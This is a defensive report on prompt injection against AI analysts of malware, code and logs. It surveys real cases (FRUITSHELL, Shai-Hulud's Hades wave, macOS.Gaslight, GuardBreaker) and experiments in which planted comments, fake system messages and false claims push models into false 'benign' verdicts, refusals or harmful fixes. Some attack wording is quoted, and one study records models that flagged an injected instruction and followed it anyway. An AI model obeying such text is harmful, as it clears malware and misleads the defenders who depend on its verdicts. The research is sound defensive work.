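# Detecting when an AI analyst's output has been quietly subverted

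## What an AI analyst does and how its conclusion can be turned

An AI analyst is a language model, with or without tools, that examines an artefact and reports a conclusion about it. The artefact may be a suspected malware program, the source code of a software package, a server's logs or the image of a seized disk. The conclusion is a verdict such as "malicious", "benign" or "vulnerable", usually with a written explanation. Security teams want AI analysts because their staff can't examine every artefact. Microsoft's Defender products scan more than a billion devices, and experts still have to review some of the software by hand, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*.

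An attacker may have written the artefact that the AI analyst examines. An attacker who expects a language model to read it can add text aimed at the model that has no effect on what the program does. The usual aim is a false pass, in which the analyst judges something harmful to be harmless and its report otherwise looks like any other. The defender then has to notice that the report is wrong without already knowing the right answer.

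### One file through the pipeline

An AI analyst might be given a Windows program that arrived as an email attachment and matches no antivirus signature. Ordinary software first extracts a selection from the file for the model to read because, as *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out, a program of realistic size is too long for a model to take in as raw bytes.

In *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a framework for sorting suspicious programs, a collector parses the file's headers and sections, lists the functions the program imports from the operating system, and extracts printable strings, including web addresses and commands. This is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The collector can also run Ghidra, which turns machine code back into something like C source code. Its output is often too long to pass on whole, so the collector ranks functions with developer-assigned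 names above those with automatic ones and cuts the list at a fixed limit. A further optional step is dynamic analysis, in which the collector runs the program for 60 seconds in a freshly restored virtual machine and records the files, processes and network traffic. It also records whether the run worked, because a failed run does not show that a behaviour is absent.

All of this goes into a prompt as one structured bundle. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a very plain prompt that describes the model as an expert in reverse engineering, supplies the decompiled code and requires a single true-or-false answer. Choi uses a more guarded prompt, which marks everything taken from the file as untrusted data, tells the model to ignore instructions inside it, and allows four labels: benign, suspicious, malicious and unknown.

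Other analysts choose their own steps. Microsoft's prototype, Project Ire, examines a program function by function with decompilers and other tools, and adds each finding to a log that human reviewers can audit. A validator tool can check its report's claims against that log before the system classifies the file. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes models that connect directly to a reverse-engineering session, and raises concern about a model that both reads hostile input and issues the final verdict.

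A person or a script then acts on the verdict. A malicious verdict may block the file everywhere; Microsoft reports that Project Ire built one case strong enough to justify automatic blocking. A suspicious verdict puts the file in a queue, and a benign one normally means no further review. Many teams work through their queues by severity, so an attacker benefits even if the verdict only drops from "malicious" to "suspicious".

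An attacker can introduce text at almost every point before the verdict without access to the prompt or the model. Whoever wrote the file chose its strings, section names, metadata and, where they survive, function names. A rule that ranks named functions first also gives that person some influence over which code the model sees.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary

This route is called indirect prompt injection. Someone with no access to an AI system writes something that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it.

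Database software once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from evidence. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider always has some chance of misdirecting, and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the risk.

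Chat software tags each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, but a model can still mistake the source of text whose style conflicts with its tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by training small classifiers on a model's internal activations. The training passages were identical except for their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When text in the style of the model's own reasoning was tagged as a user's message, the classifiers gave an 85% probability that it was the model's reasoning and 2% that it was the user's. Style also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers reworded forged reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate of their attack fell from 61% to 10%.

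Newer models are also vulnerable to this. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that text returned by a tool passed as the user's own over 95% of the time on several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. A model could reliably identify the speaker by looking back to the latest of the special markers that separate messages, since ordinary text cannot contain them. But cues such as writing style work almost as well in training, so training doesn't force the model to learn the reliable rule. The experiment did not filter the planted text, and a tool that screened its output would presumably do better. Neither study tested malware analysts, but they give good reason to think that a prompt marking strings as untrusted makes a successful attack less likely without ruling it out.

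Even a perfect boundary would not fully protect an analyst. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt a result even when the model follows no outside instructions. An analyst has to draw conclusions from what it reads, and some of that is false.

### Four ways a conclusion fails

The analyst may **obey an injected instruction**, which is planted text that tells it what to do or say. Check Point Research found an early attempt in June 2025, a crude order to report no malware, which the two OpenAI models in its test did not follow. A person or a filter checking the artefact's strings may spot such an instruction, since few programs have a reason to contain orders to an AI reader. But the analyst's report may look normal, and filters can miss the instruction because an attacker can phrase it in countless ways.

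**A believed false claim.** The planted text gives no order. It states something untrue, and the model's reasoning takes it as fact. Choi and colleagues compared the two directly on 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious. Embedded orders turned none of the verdicts to benign. A false account of the program as a legitimate security product turned 30. The suspicious evidence stayed in full view, and the model explained it away in a well-formed chain of reasoning that broke none of its instructions. (Two other models in the same test never went as far as "benign", and success rates vary a great deal from one experiment to another.)

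Of the four failures, this one leaves the fewest visible signs. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that research questions on the web, judges defences that separate instructions from data ineffective against planted content that contains no instructions. Detectors that look for wording typical of injection attacks do little better. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that they score 0.43 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, against attacks that work by changing the context. Any traces are outside the report, such as a digital signature that conflicts with a claim about who made a program. A defender can therefore check provenance, meaning where a piece of evidence came from and who controlled its content.

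Some planted text tries to make the analyst refuse the task or abort the session. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that carries fake system errors for this purpose. In Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), some leading models returned garbled text or refusals when given scripts full of planted comments. This should be the easiest failure to notice, since the analyst returns no valid verdict, but whether anyone notices depends on the pipeline. A pipeline that blocks only files explicitly judged "malicious" will let a file with no verdict through. Similarly, Choi and colleagues rank "unknown" closer to "benign" than to "suspicious" because an abstention prompts no immediate action.

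**An attacker can hide harmful code in bulk** by surrounding a few harmful lines with a mass of legitimate library code. Cloudflare found that models caught nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes. The large group held just 33 scripts, which may have differed from the small ones in other ways, but the gap is very wide. In some cases the software had cut the file to fit the model's input limit, so the model never saw the harmful part. A pipeline can log such cuts. In other cases the whole file fit and the model still missed the harmful lines, and then the only sign is the file's size. Searching for planted text doesn't detect this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to plant any.

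A tampered tool that gives the analyst false output can produce the same wrong verdict, and so can a poisoned model like those in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025).

### Wrong actions and wrong conclusions

Much of the work on prompt injection concerns agents that take actions, such as sending email or moving money. A successful attack on one of these agents often causes an action that nobody requested, which a defence can watch for. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, use an invoice to show when this defence fails. A user asks an assistant to summarise an unpaid invoice. If planted text gets the assistant to pay it, this is what they call tool-selection manipulation, because the attack has added an action. If the planted text instead gets the assistant to report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500, the assistant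 takes only the actions the user wanted, but the content is wrong. They call this content-only manipulation, and a check on which tools ran, and in what order, cannot detect it.

A false pass is content-only manipulation. The analyst opens the file, runs the decompiler and writes its report, as it would for any other file. It makes no forbidden tool calls, so a defence that monitors actions can't detect the manipulation. The standard advice for agents also fits this case poorly. David C recommends fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do, and favours cutting the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. That makes sense for a payment tool, but this attacker only wants a false verdict, and a malware analyst has to be free to give verdicts on strangers' files.

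Chang and colleagues count a falsified answer as a disrupted task, so a defender could in principle detect one by checking whether the analyst completed its task. But that check requires the right answer, and malware classification, in Microsoft's phrase, "lacks a computable validator". Only expert review can settle whether a verdict is correct. An automatic check can confirm that a verdict is in the required format, but a false pass would also meet that requirement.

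Chang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on 40 tasks for a simulated office assistant. The original attacks all failed. They then generated variants that were content-only, stayed on the user's topic and took effect only under a stated condition. These succeeded 17.5% of the time with no added defence and 20% with MELON, a defence that runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares its behaviour. The difference is one attack, so MELON had no real effect. CaMeL, which keeps planning apart from untrusted data and enforces rules on tool calls, cut the rate to 2.5%, but the assistant then completed only 27.5% of its tasks. Because the variants changed three properties at once, the experiment cannot show how much the content-only property contributed. The condition alone could have defeated MELON if the masked run did not meet it.

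### Error rates when attacks are rare

Any check on an analyst misses some subverted cases and flags some clean ones. Its detection rate is the share of subverted cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags. The person who receives an alarm wants to know the chance that it is real, which also depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

Suppose an analyst reads 10,000 files a day and 10 of them contain planted text. A check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the clean files.

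| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |

That gives about 9.5 true alarms and 200 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. In general, with attacks making up a share *r* of the files, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*:

chance that an alarm is real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Raising the detection rate *d* to 100% would increase the chance that an alarm is real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would increase it to about 49%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of a detector in network security. Axelsson added that people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, though the evidence for this came from power stations and factories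 because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

The same arithmetic applies to recent detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one that separates attacks from other cases fairly well overall but still gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks make up 2% of cases. False alarm rates in security work may also be higher than the example's 2%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested an injection detector that had near-perfect scores on its own held-out data. It wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, which use the sort of vocabulary malware analysts read all day.

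Precision measured in one setting also transfers badly to another. On nearly 4,000 hard files, 89% of Project Ire's "malicious" verdicts were correct, while it caught 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. Taken at face value, these figures imply that more than half of the files were malicious. If only 10 files in 10,000 were malicious, the same detection and false-positive rates would make fewer than one in a hundred "malicious" verdicts correct.

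All these rates describe a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker knows the check in use and revises the artefact until it passes. If each revision had an independent 5% chance of passing the check in the example, an attacker who could test in private would need about 20 tries on average, and probably fewer because the attacker can learn from each failure. Shire and Kim tested only attackers who get no feedback, and Choi and colleagues fixed their planted text in advance and made only one attempt per file.

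Four kinds of check try to catch a wrong conclusion directly. The first runs the analysis again on input that has been paraphrased or stripped of comments, strings and other natural language, to test whether the verdict depended on the attacker's words. The second compares several readers that are each given different parts of the artefact, and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The third, a canary check, gives the analyst a test whose answer the defender already knows, to check that it is still following its instructions. The fourth compares the analyst's report with a record of what the program does when it runs in an isolated environment.

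## Malware and software packages found carrying text for AI analysts

Attackers were planting text for AI analysts by January 2025. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for the security group Cisco Talos, counts FRUITSHELL as the first known malware to carry such text. FRUITSHELL is a short PowerShell script that opens a reverse shell, a connection out from the victim's computer that gives whoever is at the other end a command line. The script begins with a two-line comment. The first line is an injected instruction that discourages AI systems from analysing the file, and the second describes the script as a harmless generator of prime numbers. That description is easy to disprove because the script contains no code that generates primes.

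The script's intended users are less clear. Google's threat intelligence group reported that it was active in the wild, while Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a tool for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Criminals often use such tools too, so both accounts may be right.

Check Point Research reported the next case in June 2025, the prototype whose crude order two OpenAI models ignored. Someone in the Netherlands had uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. Its author named it Skynet and apparently hadn't finished it, because it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. The planted text was an instruction to act as a calculator and give a fixed reply that would look like a clean verdict. The test covered one clumsy text and two models, o3 and GPT-4.1,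 and Check Point could only speculate about why the author had included the text.

### Package attacks and state-aligned groups in 2026

On 8 June 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The releases were part of Hades, one wave of the longer Shai-Hulud campaign. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) describes a package that, on import, ran a bundled JavaScript program to collect credentials and try to spread itself. The security company Socket found that the JavaScript began with a large comment written like system instructions, which an operator gives a model to govern its behavior. VPN Central's *New Shai-Hulud Wave Hits PyPI Packages Used by MCP and Bioinformatics Developers* interprets the comment as aimed at weak AI triage systems that pass whole files to a model without isolating them as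 untrusted data.

According to ESET, another security company, the fake instructions came with material that models typically refuse to discuss. A third company, StepSecurity, found text in the same broader campaign instructing any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The campaign therefore tried both to make models refuse the analysis and to make them report malware as safe. Zscaler compared Hades with two earlier waves and found text for AI scanners only in Hades. However, SentinelLABS notes that the leaked source code of Shai-Hulud also contained a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

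ESET also describes a package on npm, the main repository for JavaScript, whose main file repeated a stock chatbot compliment tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. This planted text gave no order and made no relevant claim. The attacker presumably hoped to fill the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once, so that it would never reach the script. Counting repeated lines would expose this file, if someone thought to do it.

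macOS.Gaslight is more elaborate. SentinelLABS analysed it in June 2026, after someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May. It is a Mac backdoor that steals browser data and a copy of the user's keychain, and it carries 38 fake system messages in 3.5 kilobytes of text. The messages concern expired tokens, exhausted memory, full disks and repeated failures, and some are bogus warnings about injection vulnerabilities. The text around them imitates the markers with which an analysis pipeline separates its own instructions from the file's contents, so a model may take the messages for news about its own session. The aim, in SentinelLABS's judgement, is to make the model abort, cut short or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

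At the end of August 2026, ESET announced a much simpler attempt, which it named GuardBreaker. A script used against a target in Ukraine to download and install malware called MATCHBOIL contained an unrelated comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the attackers wanted a model to refuse the request and stop analyzing the script before it reached the harmful code. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), the attackers belong to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has passed targets to the military intelligence hackers known as Sandworm. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether analysis tools such as IDA and Wireshark were running, so a comment aimed at AI analysts fits its habits.

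Neither SentinelLABS nor ESET reports testing the planted text on a model. In both cases the intended effect is inferred from the wording, though it is hard to think of another reason to include such text.

### The Talos collection

Cisco Talos has searched for such text systematically. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that searches the metadata of malware collections, including extracted strings and antivirus labels, without downloading the files. It has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for strings explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. In October 2026, Fetterman reported on four malware families with this kind of text: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos collected 84 samples from these families between January 2025 and July 2026.

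Attackers copy this text from each other. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, its comment turned up word for word in nine other scripts. Talos attributes these to at least four separate actors, and none of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL. The people who add such text also vary widely in skill. MANTLEMAZE, which carries text for a language model, is at the skilled end. Cadieux (2026) notes in *Making sure the checks get printed* that it abuses vulnerable drivers to switch off a computer's security software from inside the operating system's kernel.

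Talos also tested whether the text works. According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux, in a newsletter published the same day, gives 35% as the rate for these techniques generally. Fetterman's narrower claim is safer to use, since the best techniques must have a higher success rate than the average across all of them. The figure is a rate per test run, so it can't be converted into a share of real malware that got past real analysts. Even so, 35% would be plenty for an attacker, because adding a comment takes almost no effort and a comment that fails leaves the malware working as before, though someone might notice the comment.

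### Planted text on the open web

In a much larger search of web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injection attacks, and added pages from two services that scan internet-connected machines. After checking the matches, they confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. Here too, most injections were copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them.

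Most of this text has little to do with hiding crime. About 78% of the injections are in content from the site's own operator. The largest group, about 8,900, is meant to disrupt any AI system that reads the page, mostly by making it produce garbage. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from AI systems, and 3,100 are meant to expose automated visitors. An AI analyst examining saved web pages, such as those on a seized disk, will therefore encounter text planted by people with no interest in the investigation.

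Injections were also rare. The researchers found them on 9,676 pages in the main crawl, or about eight per million addresses. At that rate, a detector that caught every injection and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean pages would still raise around 125 false alarms for each real injection. The rate for files in a malware queue is presumably higher, but nobody has published it.

The study then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each to summarise the affected page in four different forms. When the page was stripped to plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs (8% for the small models). When they received the page's HTML, the rate was 1.1%, probably because the code showed that the text was in a comment or in an element hidden from human visitors. Malware pipelines often lose similar context when they extract a program's strings and pass them on as a list.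 The result suggests that each string should keep a label showing where in the file it came from, although summarising a web page is a different and easier task than judging a program.

Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series flagged the attack in 25% of runs, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. A warning in an AI analyst's report should therefore raise an alarm even when the verdict is "benign".

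### Whether planted text is always detectable

Fetterman concludes from the Talos collection that planted text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable", because a language model has to be able to read it. Cadieux accordingly advises security teams to flag imperative language addressed to analysis systems wherever it appears in a program.

Planted text must be readable when it reaches the model, but a file can store it in another form. Malware authors routinely encrypt strings, and Skynet's author encrypted most of the strings in that program. ESET points out that some AI analysts can call unpackers and deobfuscators, tools that restore code and text to readable form, so planted text might become readable only partway through the analysis. Khodayari and colleagues mention a Palo Alto Networks report of web page injections that were obfuscated or generated dynamically,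 and concede that their phrase search would miss obfuscated and non-English wording. A defender who relies on searching for planted text should therefore search both the original file and everything the model receives, including the output of its tools.

An attack can go undetected even when its text is readable. The messages in macOS.Gaslight were strange enough that any person who saw them would have asked questions. Yet about a month after the program was uploaded to VirusTotal, no static engine there flagged it, according to SentinelLABS. Apple's own rule for it matched only the exact file and not any text inside, so a slightly altered copy would have passed. This doesn't show that the fake messages fooled anyone, because these engines aren't language models.

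Searching for suspicious phrases also produces many false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of their 27,860 matches in the main crawl as injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Searches of software have a similar problem because a growing number of legitimate programs use a language model and contain instructions for it. A filter has to distinguish those instructions from ones meant for the AI analyst.

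A false claim in ordinary words is the hardest case to detect. Talos defines its category as malware with embedded natural-language *instructions*, and within that definition its claim of detectability is nearly right. A false claim falls outside the definition and need not mention AI. The difference can be small. In FRUITSHELL's comment, the first line is recognisable because it addresses AI systems, but the second, about prime numbers, could appear in any programming exercise. No list of suspicious phrases would catch the second line alone. A reader can recognise it as an attack only by comparing it with the code and finding it untrue, which is the job the AI analyst was given.

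This weakness matters because false claims may be more effective than embedded orders. In the *ALIBI* experiment, described earlier, a false account of the program changed most of one model's verdicts to "benign", while embedded orders changed none. Phrase filters are still worth running because they take few resources and catch the many attackers who copy known wording, but an adaptive attacker can evade them just by choosing different words.

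### What case reports leave out

The cases establish intent, because a comment that addresses AI systems and does nothing when the program runs has no plausible purpose except to influence an AI reader. The cases also document a range of techniques and their spread from one-off scripts to a large package campaign and to groups aligned with two governments.

The published cases can't show how often planted text succeeds in the field, because every one became known when somebody noticed the text. If an AI analyst wrongly clears malicious code and nobody looks again, the case goes unreported. The published cases are therefore weighted towards text that failed or was conspicuous enough for a person to spot.

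The search methods also bias the results. Talos searched for strings addressed to AI systems, so its collection leaves out malware without them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections try to override the model's task directly, but most of their search phrases were variations on that tactic. Neither result is evidence that false claims are rare, because malware with a convincing false description of itself could be common and still appear in neither collection.

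Most of the known malware cases date from 2026, which may mean that there were more attacks, that more people were looking for them, or both. Google counted 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to figures cited by Khodayari and colleagues, but trends on web pages are a poor guide to trends in malware.

A security company could learn more from its own archive by finding the files that its AI analyst passed but later evidence showed to be malicious, and counting how many contain planted text, including false claims. This would at least start from the analyst's failures, though it would miss those that were never discovered. Otherwise, success rates have to come from controlled experiments such as Cloudflare's, in which the researchers know the right answer for every file.

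### Refusals and crashed sessions

Several of the 2026 cases aimed to prevent the model from giving any verdict. The forbidden material in Hades, the repeated compliment in the npm package, macOS.Gaslight and GuardBreaker would all help an attacker if the pipeline let files through whenever the model returned nothing. A pipeline should therefore never treat a refusal or a crashed session as a clean verdict. ESET recommends that missing output trigger further checks, and that no model have sole authority to declare code safe.

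One way to build this in is to mark every file "not analysed" at the start and change that to "benign" only when the analyst has returned a valid verdict covering the whole file. Coverage matters because macOS.Gaslight also tries to cut the analysis short, and a model that stops halfway may still return a well-formed "benign" for the half it has read. The surrounding software should keep the record of what the model received, since planted text can distort the model's own account.

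Running the same model again on the same file may well produce the same refusal, so a different kind of check is more useful, such as a conventional scanner, a person, or a run of the program in an isolated environment. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that some of these checks may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. Another option is a model that refuses security work less readily. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that defenders need to be able to customise the guardrails of the models they use.

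A missing verdict can also have a harmless cause. In the web study, 20% of runs on HTML pages and 26% of runs on raw server responses ended in errors because the input was too long for some of the models. A pipeline that treated every failure as an attack would block many large, harmless files. The pipeline should record why each run failed, so that length errors and refusals can be handled differently. Software can split an oversized file and submit it in parts, but a person should review a script whose comment about nuclear weapons made a model refuse.

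Sending every failure to a person causes delays, and ESET warns that attackers could exploit them by steering an AI agent towards steps that need human review. If the pipeline holds each file until its review is finished, attackers gain little from the delay, but harmless files that fail have to wait too.

Anyone measuring an analyst's resistance should also count failures separately. On raw server responses, the models followed the planted instruction in only 0.2% of runs, but Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading this as near-perfect resistance, because many of the models had failed before they produced a usable answer. A pipeline that treated those errors as clean verdicts would have passed about a quarter of the pages unread.

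## Experiments on how often planted text changes a verdict

In controlled experiments, results ranged from no measurable effect to success in 96% of runs. The experiments differ too much for one rate to describe AI analysts in general, but comparing them gives a fair idea of when planted text works.

### Comments in malicious scripts

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the threat report behind the file-size figures given earlier, began with a March 2026 investigation into a surge of proxy scripts on Workers, the company's service for running customers' code. One script contained thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI systems in several languages. Cloudflare's researchers then took 100 scripts that they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, added comments assuring AI readers that the code was safe, and asked seven models for verdicts. The report identifies the models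 only as flagship or cheaper.

A first round of 2,700 calls used short excerpts with all the comments in one block at the top. The comments mostly backfired, because most of the cheaper models treated a block of safety claims as suspicious. The second round, of 18,400 calls, used whole scripts where they fitted and scattered the comments through the code. Without planted comments, the models called 67.3% of the scripts malicious on average. The average fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few reassuring comments push a model slightly towards a "benign" verdict, while a large number look like fraud.

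File size could explain much of this pattern. The researchers added set numbers of comments, such as 1, 20 or 1,000, and 20 comments make up a much larger share of a small file than of a big one. The group below 1% must include more of the big files, and the group above 25% more of the small ones. The models caught far more of the small files than of the big ones, with or without planted comments. In one size group that the report singles out, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points. An attacker who kept comments below 1% of a small file might gain nothing.

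The results for individual models are better evidence that comments matter, because they compare the same scripts with and without comments. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments. Another's reached 91% at 1,000 comments, apparently because it treated the repetition as a sign of malice. One flagship model's rate hardly changed with small numbers of comments but rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000. The language of the comments also mattered. Large numbers of Russian comments raised one model's detection rate by 14 points, while some models were more likely to trust scripts with Estonian comments.

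The garbled answers and refusals mentioned earlier came from two flagship models, at 1,000 or more comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed responses from its comparison by comment share, so the rates in that comparison cover only runs that produced a verdict. The test also included no harmless scripts, so a model could score very well by flagging every file with comments addressed to AI, even if this caused many false alarms elsewhere.

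The low detection rate for the largest files may partly reflect the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes. Every script over 3 megabytes had to be shortened before any model could read it.

### Comments that claim a prior audit

An insider can attack an AI code reviewer in a similar way, by adding a comment that says the security team has already approved a piece of vulnerable code. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 code samples, most of them 15 to 60 lines long and each with one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed the samples with and without such comments. The comments cited invented ticket numbers, claimed that other systems were handling the danger, and told the reviewer not to report the vulnerability.

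The planted comments had almost no overall effect. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities in uncommented code and 94% with the comments. GPT-5.2 fell from 93.0% to 91.9%, and DeepSeek Chat rose from 89% to 93%. The three open-weight models started much lower, at 53–72%, but the comments did not mislead them more often.

Because each sample appeared in both forms, Thornton could count the verdicts that changed. If the comments worked, new misses should clearly outnumber new detections. The five commercial models had 14 new misses and 13 new detections, and the three open-weight models had 34 new misses and 40 new detections. These differences are about what chance variation between runs would produce, and no model showed a statistically significant change.

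The experiment would very probably have detected a ten-point drop in a strong model's detection rate. It could have missed a five-point drop, which by Thornton's calculation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or references to real security standards, were no more effective on the 30 samples that included them. Three models missed the flaw in one sample only when it carried the comments. That might matter to an attacker who needs to hide just one flaw, but with so many samples it could be luck.

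All these comments were fixed in advance. Comments adapted to the target seem to be much more dangerous. *Adaptive Agentic Attacks on LLM-Based Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that they consistently kept detectors from flagging real vulnerabilities.

Thornton also tested defences and advises against removing comments, because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when they were removed. But 89% is also the model's score on code that never had comments, and Thornton attributes the difference between the two figures to chance in the same paper. In the most successful defence, the model verified findings from a conventional code scanner, which raised detection to 96.9%. Thornton had already confirmed that such scanners could find every vulnerability in the set, so the gain would probably be smaller on real code.

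### Strings in compiled programs

Compilers discard comments, so an attacker who distributes a compiled program needs text that survives, such as a string. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) built four small, harmless programs. Each contained a string that imitated the decompiler's output for another program, along with sentences that said the real output was faulty. An automated search adjusted those sentences until they worked on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

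Qwen3-8B, using Ghidra, then described the wrong program in all four cases. For example, it reported that a program that prints a greeting calculates Fibonacci numbers. The same four files also misled GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was not used in the search. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model often judges a text's source by its style.

Crawford and colleagues report four successes without saying how many other programs they tried, so the experiment gives no success rate. None of the programs was malware. Ghidra cuts strings at 2,048 characters, so the imitation has to fit within that length. A large program would need such a string in many of its functions, and a person who opened the file would easily notice the strings.

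### Poisoned logs and telemetry

Planting text in logs is easier than planting it in programs, since anyone who can send a request to a public server can usually get some text recorded. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, used this method to attack agents that diagnose faults in IT systems from telemetry (logs, performance figures and records of requests). Their tool sent malformed requests that caused errors and contained a false explanation for them. The requests also recommended a fix that would have weakened the system, for example by rolling software back to a version with known flaws.

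The agents proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two agent designs and two models. GPT-4o did so in 96% of its trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injected instructions in the setting that was easiest for the attacker. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs.

The successful text combined a false claim with a recommendation, and it looked like the diagnosis the agent was trying to find. The agent had to explain an alarm, but the applications had no faults, so little evidence pointed to another cause. An agent investigating a real fault might be harder to mislead.

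The researchers then built a filter that replaces user-written fields with neutral labels before the agent reads the logs, and all the attacks failed. Diagnosing faults seldom requires those fields, but security analysts often need them because the text an intruder typed may be the only evidence of the attempted break-in.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested an analyst with that problem. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 120 synthetic records of attacks in each condition. The table gives the planted text's success rates under a plain prompt. The planted text succeeded if the model labelled the record "benign", left out or played down the attack in a summary, or advised against taking action.

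| Planted text | Label | Summary | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to disregard instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Note from a supposed administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the system's own output | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers report no runs without planted text, but the last row serves as a rough control. The model always described the attack properly when the record contained that row's text, so poor summarising can't explain the 96%.

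Planted text posing as an administrator changed labels 68% of the time. Telling the model that the fields were untrusted, and marking where each began and ended, cut that rate to 15%, but it rose to 33% when the researchers also limited the model to a fixed set of answers. The strongest defence reduced the average success rate across all kinds of text and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. Text imitating system output still spoiled 38% of summaries.

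### Why the rates differ

Planted orders that used stock phrases worked poorly in the log and telemetry experiments, as they did in the earlier test on Windows programs. Such orders seem to have worked better until recently. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from older published results, and it predicted that direct orders would change 92% of labels, but they changed none of the real model's labels. Developers have presumably trained their models against the best-known phrases.

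Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) compared orders with claims more carefully in *Beyond Instruction Override*, by fixing the harmful outcome and varying only the argument for it. Their 90 cases involve agents that do office work, maintain software or settle marketplace disputes. In one case, a buyer wants a larger refund than the order record allows. The buyer's message can ask for the sum outright, cite an invented policy, or misstate the authorised amount. Averaged over five models with no defence, outright requests succeeded in 15.0% of runs, invented rules in 21.2%, false statements about the current situation in 18.6%, and misleading interpretations of what the agent saw in 12.4%.

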